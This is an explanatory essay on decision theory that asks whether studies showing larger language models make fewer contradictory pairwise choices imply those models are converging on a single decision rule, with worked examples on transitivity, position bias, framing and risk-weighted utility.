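# Inferring a single decision rule from rising behavioral coherence in neural networks

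## What is a decision rule, and what do coherence scores measure?

A decision rule is a procedure that takes a set of options, some beliefs about the world and some values, and returns a choice. Under the best-known rule, maximizing expected utility, the chooser multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Decision theory, the study of such rules, has mostly dealt with human choosers, but researchers have recently applied its tools to large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants. They ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and count how often its choices contradict one another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Center for AI Safety, reported that larger models contradict themselves less. Some readers infer that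 these networks are settling on one way of deciding as they grow. Whether that follows depends on what the counts measure and what "one way of deciding" means.

### Preferences and contradictions

To prefer A to B is to rank A above B. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that many economists instead use "revealed preference", which defines a preference as just a pattern of choices. Tests of language models start from the models' answers, so "the model prefers A to B" can safely mean only that the model picks A over B more often than not.

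Coherence is freedom from contradictions, but there are several kinds of contradiction, so a claim of coherence has to state which kind it means. Completeness requires the chooser to rank any two options or consider them equal. A person has incomplete preferences if they cannot say whether the extinction of the giant panda would be worse than the destruction of the pyramids, and do not think the two equally bad. Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. Framing invariance requires that choices stay the same when the same options are reworded or reordered. A patient violates it by accepting an operation described as having a 90 percent survival rate but refusing the same operation when it is described as having a 10 percent death rate.

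The usual argument against intransitive preferences is the money pump. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer sells her C for A plus 10 cents, then B for C plus 10 cents, then A for B plus 10 cents. She now has the stamp she came with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that stamps and money combine into packages she can compare, and that there is always some amount worth paying for the next swap, however much she has already lost.

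A single procedure, applied consistently, can still produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose a shopper compares boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She ignores differences too slight to notice and chooses by whichever color still differs. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Her preferences form a cycle even though she used the same procedure each time. A procedure does guarantee transitive choices if it scores each option independently of the other options and picks the one with the highest score.

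### Three things that "how a model decides" can mean

People who ask how a model decides may be asking what it values. A utility function represents those values by assigning numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred ones. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. At this stage, the numbers show only the order of preference. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the scores 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe her preferences equally well.

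To measure how far apart the cities are for her, we have to use lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard method, which is to find the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she considers exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives Cardiff a three-quarters chance, Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff. This method assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when this assumption is justified. Besides completeness and transitivity, her preferences must satisfy two conditions on lotteries. Continuity requires that when B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not reverse their order.

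How someone values outcomes doesn't determine how they handle risk. For example, two travelers both value Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1. They can choose either a certain trip to Bangkok or a ticket with a 90 percent chance of Cardiff and a 10 percent chance of Amsterdam. One maximizes expected utility and takes the ticket, since 0.9 is more than 0.75. The other judges each option by its worst possible result and takes Bangkok. They would still never disagree over a choice between two certain trips. Other rules fall between these two, such as philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which adds a function for how readily a person trades chances of something good against risks of something bad.

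Decision rules also differ in how they treat the link between an act and the state of the world. Causal decision theory weighs an act by what it would bring about, while evidential decision theory weighs it by what it is evidence for, whether or not the act causes it. The two theories recommend different acts in Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes as follows. A chooser can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that she would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that she would take both. When she chooses, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty.

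Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, and count dollars as utility. The evidential theorist weights each payoff by the probability of the prediction given her act. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one. The causal theorist points out that her act cannot change what is in the box. Whatever probability she gives to the million being there, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so she takes both. The two theorists have the same values and attitude to risk, and both follow the formula "maximize expected utility", but they choose differently. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, describes the dispute as being over whether to act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether a high correlation between the act and something desirable is motive enough.

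Of these three, only the treatment of risk and the treatment of acts belong to the decision rule. Values are an input to the rule, so a network's values or its rule could change without the other changing.

### Fitting a rule and following one

The results about utility functions above are what decision theorists call representation theorems. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) describes their common form, in which behavior satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective rationalizes it. The objective may be a utility function, a set of probabilities, or both. The theorems establish that suitable numbers exist, but not whether anything inside the chooser computes with them.

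A program's choices can fit a decision rule that the program doesn't follow. For example, two programs might each choose between any two of 500 outcomes. The first stores a score for each outcome and returns the outcome with the higher score. The second stores no scores, only a table of 124,750 answers, one for every possible pair, filled in so that there are no cycles. The programs give the same answer for every pair, and a utility function fits both perfectly, but only the first follows the rule "take the option with the higher utility".

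Andrews stresses that coherence does not restrict which objective rationalizes the behavior, and that many utility functions may fit even one finite set of purchases equally well. If a model's answers in a given set satisfy the axioms, no further test of those answers can show that the model is irrational in the relevant sense. Satisfying the axioms also does not show what computation produced the answers.

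### How a forced-choice test produces a score

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to a ten percent fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as option A and option B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told the model to reply with only the letter. In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to vary. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes and pooled the counts. This gave the frequency with which the model chose each outcome in a pair, for example 80 percent for one and 20 percent for the other.

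To avoid asking about all 124,750 pairs, the team began with a random selection and fitted provisional utilities. They then added pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far, refitting the utilities after each round.

The fitting uses a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that wobbles from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. The probability of choosing x over y is then

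P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here μ(x) and μ(y) are the average utilities of the two outcomes, and σ²(x) and σ²(y) are their variances, which measure the wobble. If the two utilities vary independently, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. It converts the mean of the difference, divided by the standard deviation of the difference, into the probability that x has the higher utility. Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so if x averages 1, y averages 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time. If each variance is 2 instead, the figure drops to about 69 percent.

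A computer searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed frequencies. The researchers then test the fitted utilities on held-out comparisons, and the share in which the utilities correctly predict the model's favorite is a consistency score. It measures consistency because the formula gives x more than an even chance exactly when μ(x) exceeds μ(y), so the predicted favorites always form a single ranking without cycles. A model whose actual favorites formed cycles could not match those predictions well.

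Other scores come from the same answers. For transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues drew triads of outcomes at random and computed the probability of a cycle. The baseline is one quarter, the rate expected from tossing a fair coin for every pair, because two of the eight ways of settling three pairs are circular. Completeness is harder to score, since a model that must answer A or B cannot decline to compare. As a proxy, they measured how decisively a model favors one outcome across variations of the same question. For risk, they used lotteries and measured the gap between the utility a model's choices imply for a lottery and the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities.

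Pooling the two orders limits what the utility score can detect. If a model answers "A" to a question whichever outcome is labeled "A", it violates framing invariance, yet the pooled count is 50–50 and the fit records indifference. Mazeika and colleagues defend pooling on the ground that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has no third option. Even if they are right, a good utility fit is not evidence of framing invariance, which needs separate checks. They ran some of these by translating the questions into six other languages, changing the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placing the questions in long software logs, then correlating the resulting utilities.

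Economists have their own coherence scores, which Andrews proposes to apply to language models. One measures the incoherence of a set of probabilities by the largest guaranteed loss, per unit staked, that they lead to. For example, a forecaster who gives both rain and no rain a 60 percent chance will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, and will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Another score, the critical cost efficiency index, applies to purchases at varying prices. An index of 0.95 means, roughly, that the contradictions among the purchases disappear once every budget shrinks by 5 percent. Andrews recommends assigning the model one role for each batch of questions, since it is unclear whether answers given in different roles ought to agree.

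### The inference from coherence to one rule

The inference under examination has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The consistency scores of language models rise with scale.
2. A network that applied a single decision rule to all its choices would get high consistency scores.
3. Therefore, as networks grow, they are consolidating toward a single decision rule.

Consolidation means that one decision rule replaces many separate habits of choice, during training or with scale. Mazeika and colleagues do not state the argument in this form. Their basic claim is that larger models' choices "more closely resemble those of an agent with a well-defined utility function", which is about how well a utility function fits those choices. Elsewhere they go further and write of genuine internal utilities and the hallmarks of expected utility maximizers, and readers can easily read the conclusion above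 into those phrases.

Premise 1 depends on measurement, and Andrews regards the strength of the finding as contested. Premise 2 holds for rules that score each option separately, which excludes the ornament shopper. The inference from the premises to the conclusion is in doubt because Premise 2 establishes only that a single rule leads to high scores, while the conclusion requires that high scores be unlikely without a single rule.

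People who expect consolidation have two reasons besides the scores. First, contradictory choices cost money. Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who found that language models' incoherent probabilities and circular preferences leave them open to sure-loss bets and money pumps, so a developer who wants a model to trade or negotiate has a motive to train the contradictions out. Second, a single rule is more compact. The program that scores each outcome needs 500 numbers, while the table needs 124,750 answers, and adding one outcome would take one more number in the program but 500 more answers in the table. If training favors compact solutions, a network with many choices to make might develop one rule rather than a large stock of habits.

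## Is the coherence of language models' choices rising?

Premise 1 is that language models' consistency scores rise with scale. Most of the evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary chat models on their 500 outcomes in early 2025. The models range from a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to one of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The study's charts order the models by their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in general knowledge, so "scale" here means capability more than size.

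As MMLU accuracy rises, the probability that a model's preferences among three outcomes form a cycle drops sharply, to below 1 percent in the largest models. The fitted utilities predict a growing share of the held-out comparisons, and the models favor one outcome in each pair more decisively. The team reports similar trends for choices between lotteries.

In another test, the researchers replaced the A-or-B choices with open questions, such as which one painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They then compared each answer with the utilities they had fitted to the model's forced choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time, and smaller models did so less often. The utilities therefore carry over to open questions, but imperfectly, even in the largest models.

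### What a low cycle rate rules out

When coin tosses decide every choice, only about a quarter of triads are circular, but a larger set of choices is rarely free of cycles. Among n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair can go two ways, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of choice. Only n! of these are transitive, one for each ranking of the options. With five options, 120 of the 1,024 patterns are transitive, or 11.7 percent. With ten options, about one in ten million are.

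A cycle rate below 1 percent therefore rules out independent random answers, but it doesn't require a fine-grained ranking. Suppose a model sorted the 500 outcomes into five equal grades from terrible to wonderful, always picked the outcome with the higher grade, and chose at random between outcomes of the same grade. Cycles could arise only among three outcomes of the same grade. About one random triad in 25 meets that condition, and random choices would make a quarter of those circular, so the overall cycle rate would be about 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues asked more often about pairs with similar utilities, which would expose more of these random choices than a random selection of pairs would. Still, a model can get close to their best figure if it reliably picks good outcomes over bad ones, even if its other choices are erratic.

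A cycle rate of 1 percent also means many contradictions when there are many options. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triads, of which about 207,000 would be cycles.

### How pooling the two orders hides framing effects

Suppose a model always picks x over y when x comes first, and picks x 20 percent of the time when x comes second. If half the questions use each order, the model picks x (100 + 20)/2 = 60 percent of the time, and the fit records a mild preference for x. But the model picked the first option every time when that was x, and 80 percent of the time when it was y. A model that picked x 60 percent of the time in both orders would produce the same pooled figure. If the better outcome in every pair won by this margin, the position-driven model would also get a perfect transitivity score.

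Mazeika and colleagues support their view that such answers express indifference with an example from GPT-4o. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It picked the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, pooling the two orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out comparisons.

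This is good evidence that the models' answers depend on the outcomes as well as on the letters, but weaker evidence of indifference. Someone who is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,100 to the car. If a model still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, its preferences would be incomplete, because it would not rank the car against either sum. The example can't show whether this happens, because its sums are thousands of dollars apart.

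Order effects became rarer in larger models, but they didn't disappear. In close comparisons, GPT-4o leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward "B". The team reported high correlations across changes of language, phrasing and option labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but results from two models by one developer can't show whether framing invariance improves with scale.

### Later measurements of pairwise choices

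*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) applies the same measure of cycles to 20 models, using questions from Quora and work tasks from the GDPval benchmark. On the Quora questions, cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67, so capability accounts for about 45% of the variation between models.

Position bias, the tendency to favor an option because it is listed first or second, explains part of this trend. When a model has a strong position bias, its pooled counts are close to 50–50, so small random differences decide which option is ahead, and this produces cycles. Excluding the models that picked one position about 76 percent of the time or more weakens the Quora correlation to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. On the GDPval tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 is −0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a sample this small could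 easily miss a real trend.

*AI Revealed Preferences* treats the unfiltered figures as more representative, on the grounds that the cause of a cycle should not matter. That is reasonable if the question is only how models behave. But the cause matters for inferring a decision rule, because a model's cycle rate can fall when it loses a bias toward answering "A", without any change in how it weighs the options.

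In some tests, even small models score close to the maximum. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which examines choices between investment portfolios, reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. When the portfolios were nearly identical, many of the models still favored the one in a particular position.

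*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on gambles from experiments on human transitivity. A typical question offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 or an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. Half of the models were base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, and half were chat models. The experiment produced 60,000 choices, using five sets of five gambles, six ways of writing the numbers, both orders of presentation and ten random seeds.

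Song and colleagues checked the choices against two versions of transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that the majority choices between pairs of options not form a cycle. The mixture model requires choice frequencies that a chooser could produce by drawing a ranking at random each time and following it. In 600 checks, they found 11 clear failures, all from chat models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the question gave the chance as a percentage and put a dollar sign before the prize, so the format of the numbers may matter too.

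The base models passed every check, but that doesn't show they had stable preferences. Song and colleagues also pooled the two orders, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would satisfy both versions of transitivity.

Newer models aren't always more coherent than older ones. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) presents a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, and also tests language models as judges of such answers. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7 percent of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3 percent, although GPT-4o is the oldest of the three.

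Results also look worse when a test demands a perfect ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models' choices between moral violations reveal a ranking of seven principles, such as authority. Llama 4 was tested at the four most severe levels of violation, with the two situations in each question presented in both orders. It produced a perfect ranking in only one of these eight tests, and that ranking disappeared when the order was reversed. But in each failed test, only one or two of the 35 possible triads of principles were circular, a rate of 3 to 6 percent. Coin tosses would produce a perfect ranking of seven options only about once in 400 attempts. Llama 4's choices were thus far from random, even though no ranking held in both orders.

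### Contradictions that are not cycles

A model's choices can be inconsistent without forming a cycle. Suppose a model picks A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time. The gap between A and C should be at least as wide as either of the smaller gaps, so the model should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. A model that picked A over C only 60 percent of the time would violate this condition, even though it would still usually pick A over B, B over C and A over C, which is not a cycle.

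*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this condition in every model and dataset it covers. For example, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, violates it on the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The violations are larger than one ranking plus random noise would produce, assuming the noise is the same for every option.

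That proviso matters for the results of Mazeika and colleagues, whose utility model lets the variance differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.1 for A and B and 8.9 for C. By the formula in the previous section, A beats B 99 percent of the time, B beats C 63 percent of the time, and A beats C only 75 percent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the averages form a single ranking. The violations are therefore evidence against the simplest model, a single ranking with uniform noise, but a single utility function with uneven noise could still produce some of them.

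### Improving one option step by step

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this on a large scale in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" of seven versions of each, varying one property by degrees. A ladder about a recession, for example, would run from a severe recession at the bottom to a very mild one at the top. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each step was a clear improvement, and 100 ladders passed.

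The researchers compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose the step. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which passes if it never falls from one step to the next. For example, win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 percent pass. If the fifth were 48 instead of 65, the curve would fail, because the model would have chosen a better outcome slightly less often than a worse one. The monotonicity score is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that pass.

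| Model | Monotonicity without reasoning | Monotonicity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, scores don't rise steadily with size. Mini scored higher than the larger standard model, both with reasoning (text a model writes to work through a question before answering) and without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0 percent without reasoning, slightly more than the standard GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent. If this conjecture is right, size is a poor guide to what produces coherence.

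Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points. Outside that family the gains were small, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score fell by almost nine points. The claim that reasoning matters more than scale therefore depends mostly on one developer's models.

When asked to choose directly between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better step 97 percent of the time on average, so misunderstanding the ladders does not explain the failures. The win rates also mostly rose, and a curve that never falls could account for about 93 percent of their variation. In most cases, then, the models responded to the improvements, but unevenly. A drop in win rate from 90 to 85 percent fails the test but creates no cycle, because the model still prefers both versions to the fixed statement. A model can therefore have very few cycles and still fail the test on a large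 share of the curves.

A model can also get a high monotonicity score when its choices barely change. If it never chose any step of a ladder over a given statement, its curve would be flat at zero and would still count as monotonic. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest monotonicity score but the smallest share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend, 58 percent. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had the lowest monotonicity score of the chat models, but 86 percent of its curves had a clear upward trend. Some of the gap in their monotonicity scores may reflect how often their answers changed rather than how consistently.

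Ajayi and colleagues also found that scores differed widely by topic. Without reasoning, the average score was 38 percent for ladders about personal freedom and 68 percent for ladders about life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training texts, which would be more common on some topics than on others. But only three ladders dealt with personal freedom and four with life and species, so the difference may come from those particular ladders.

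### Changing the menu

All these tests offer two options at a time. A model that always takes the option with the highest utility should also choose consistently from longer menus. If it picks fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta, it should still pick fish when pasta is removed. Economists call this contraction consistency, or Sen's alpha, after Amartya Sen. A related condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that adding or removing a third option does not change how the chooser ranks the other two.

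Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested these conditions on film recommendations by Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The models violated transitivity in 5 to 13 percent of cases, independence in 30 to 59 percent, and Sen's alpha in 37 to 65 percent.

In these models, good results on pairs did not carry over to menus. A rule that gives each film a fixed score and recommends the highest would not produce such failures, unless the scores changed with the menu. The evidence is limited because recommending a film means guessing what a user would like, which differs from choosing between states of the world. All four models are also small, so the study can't show whether larger models handle menus better.

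### Changing the description

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) studied how descriptions affect risky choices in GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning). Each scenario had a safe, a moderate and a risky option with equal expected payoffs, and was written in two versions, one about gains and one about losses. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe human choices, predicts that people take more risks when they face losses.

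In a scenario about a championship game, the models took the safe option 89 percent of the time in the gain version and the riskiest option 86 percent of the time in the loss version. The effect reversed in a scenario about changing careers, where they took the safe option 42 percent of the time in the gain version and 87 percent in the loss version. In a scenario about a business merger, their choices barely differed between the two versions. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same problems as pure mathematics, both calculated that the options were equal and gave indifference as their answer every time.

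Most of these differences are not clear violations of framing invariance, because the two versions describe different situations. The championship game is tied in the gain version, but in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, and a sensible coach might well gamble. The options also have equal expected payoffs, so a chooser who cares only about expected payoff could pick any of them without contradiction.

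A border dispute that Payne presented in both English and French gives a cleaner comparison. In the gain version, the five model configurations together chose to negotiate 67.5 percent of the time in English and 40 percent in French. In the loss version, the rate was about 25 percent in both languages. Translation can shift the tone of a text, but the gap in the gain version suggests that particular decisions can change a lot between languages even when utilities are highly correlated across them, as they are for GPT-4o.

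Payne's results also give no sign that more capable models are less sensitive to the description. The reasoning models did not stand out from the rest. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which he considers the least capable of the group, was the least affected by the change of frame.

### Scatter in repeated answers

Pooling many answers to the same question also removes the variation between attempts. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and AI safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

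They split a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around their average:

error = bias² + variance

They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from squared bias and 0.10 from variance. A larger model has an error of 0.10, with 0.05 from each. The larger model makes smaller errors, but its error-incoherence is 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for the small one.

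Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in all the models. Harder questions tend to require longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 models, which go up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

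This seems to conflict with the gains from reasoning in the GPT-5.4 models, but Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues looked mainly at how long a model happened to reason. When Hägele's team gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

Error-incoherence also differs from the incoherence of preference cycles. A model could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on every attempt, which would be a cycle with no scatter. Another model could answer erratically from one attempt to the next and still have majority choices that form a ranking without cycles. The results therefore don't contradict the decline in cycles, but they do show that a ranking fitted to many pooled answers may be a poor predictor of what a model will do on a single attempt at a hard problem.

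### How far the premise stands

Premise 1 holds for the kind of score that prompted the inference. When models choose between pairs from a fixed list and researchers pool the answers from both orders of each pair, more capable models have fewer preference cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found this across 23 models, and the Quora results show a similar trend. Position bias in weaker models accounts for part of the trend.

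The premise does not hold for coherence in general. Monotonicity did not rise steadily with size in the one family where Ajayi and colleagues tested three sizes. The studies of menus and framing found many inconsistencies but were not designed to detect a trend with scale. A narrower claim is defensible, that more capable models' majority choices between pairs from a fixed list contain fewer cycles and fit a utility function better. This is less coherence than we would expect from a single decision rule, because a network that always took the option with the highest utility would also choose consistently when the menu changed or an option improved.

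## Which rules for weighing risk fit the same coherent choices?

If a model's choices never formed a cycle and never changed with the wording or order of the options, Premise 1 would hold in a much stronger form than the evidence supports. We still couldn't tell how the model weighs risk, because several incompatible rules produce such choices.

### Four rankings of the same gambles

A chooser has to rank three options: S pays $40 for sure, M pays $60 or $30 at even odds, and R pays $100 or $0 at even odds. If she maximizes expected value, she ranks them R, M, S. If she averages the square roots of the payoffs, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before, she ranks them M, S, R. If she judges each option by its worst payoff, she ranks them S, M, R.

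Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility can also give the order S, M, R. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, describes three components of rational choice: utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk. The chooser starts from the utility of the worst payoff, since she will get at least that much. She then adds the gain from each better payoff, weighted by r(p), where p is her probability of doing at least that well and the function r expresses her attitude to risk. For a gamble with two payoffs, this gives

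REU = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

With r(p) = p² and dollars as utility, a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, so M is worth 30 + 0.25 × 30 = 37.5. As the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out, r(p) = p reduces the formula to expected utility, while r(p) = √p describes someone who seeks risk.

The table gives each option's score under the four methods and adds an option T that pays $90 or $35 at even odds.

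| Option | Expected value | Expected square-root utility | Worst case | Risk-weighted value, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: $40 for sure | 40 | 6.32 | 40 | 40 |
| M: $60 or $30 | 45 | 6.61 | 30 | 37.5 |
| R: $100 or $0 | 50 | 5.00 | 0 | 25 |
| T: $90 or $35 | 62.5 | 7.70 | 35 | 48.75 |

All four methods would earn perfect consistency scores. Each gives every option a number that doesn't depend on the other options, so cycles cannot arise and removing an option doesn't change how the rest are ranked. The numbers depend only on payoffs and probabilities, so rewording an option doesn't affect its number. Raising a payoff never lowers an option's number, so choosers using these methods would also pass the ladder test of Ajayi and colleagues.

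The expected-value and expected square-root utility choosers follow the same decision rule but value money differently, so one ranks R first and the other ranks it last. The worst-case and risk-weighted choosers follow different rules but agree on every choice among S, M and R. Comparing how two choosers rank the options is therefore not enough to tell whether they follow the same rule.

The worst-case chooser prefers S to T, because $40 is more than $35, but the risk-weighted chooser prefers T to S. A choice like this one, where two candidate rules give different answers, is a discriminating choice.

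But an expected-utility maximizer with suitable values could match either of them. If she counts each dollar up to $40 in full and each dollar above $40 as a quarter, T is worth 43.75, S 40, M 37.5 and R 27.5, which is the risk-weighted chooser's order. If she counts each dollar above $40 as a twentieth, her order becomes S, T, M, R, which is the worst-case chooser's. The choice between S and T therefore distinguishes the two rules only if we already know how the chooser values money, and we usually have to infer a language model's values from the same choices.

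### Gambles with a single prize

Adding more choices doesn't always reveal which rule a chooser follows. Many experiments on risk offer either a sure sum or a gamble that pays a prize G with probability p and otherwise nothing. The square-root chooser and the risk-weighted chooser agree on every choice of this form. The square-root chooser values the gamble at p√G, which is the square root of p²G, so it treats the gamble as equal to p²G dollars for sure. The risk-weighted chooser values the gamble at p²G dollars directly. Both would therefore exchange R for any sure sum above $25.

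A gamble that pays something even in its worst outcome can distinguish the two choosers. M is worth about $43.71 for sure to the square-root chooser but only $37.50 to the risk-weighted chooser, so they disagree about whether M is better than S.

Choices that match expected value are just as ambiguous in this format. Someone whose utility is the square root of money and whose risk function is the risk-seeking r(p) = √p values the gamble at √p × √G = √(pG), which is also her utility for pG dollars. She would seem to be simply averaging dollars, although she values money differently and follows a different rule.

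### What the Allais choices add

Separating expected utility from risk-weighted utility, whatever the chooser's values, requires choices that test independence, the axiom about mixing the same third prize into two lotteries. The economist Maurice Allais published the classic example of such choices in 1953. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed presents its structure using a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 100. With the usual prizes, the chooser first picks between A and B, then between C and D.

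| Number drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1M | $0 | $1M | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $1M | $5M | $1M | $5M |
| 12 to 100 | $1M | $1M | $0 | $0 |

If the number is 12 or higher, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If it is from 1 to 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Independence requires the chooser to ignore the prize both options share, so someone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

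Let u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($5M) = 1.5. The expected utilities are

- A: 1
- B: 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.04
- C: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11
- D: 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15

An expected-utility maximizer with these values takes the $5 million gamble both times, choosing B and then D. With the same utilities and r(p) = p², the risk-weighted values are

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.9851
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
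- D: 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015

The risk-weighted chooser takes the sure million in the first choice and the $5 million gamble in the second. Ahmed notes that most people make the same choices.

The two choosers value a percentage point of probability differently. *Probabilistic Risk Attitudes and Local Risk Aversion* attributes the linearity of expected utility in probabilities to the independence axiom. An expected-utility maximizer therefore values going from 10 to 11 percent as much as going from 99 to 100 percent. Under r(p) = p², the first step adds 0.0021 to the weight and the second adds 0.0199, more than nine times as much. This is why the risk-weighted chooser will give up a chance of $5 million to go from 99 percent to certainty, but not to go from 10 to 11 percent.

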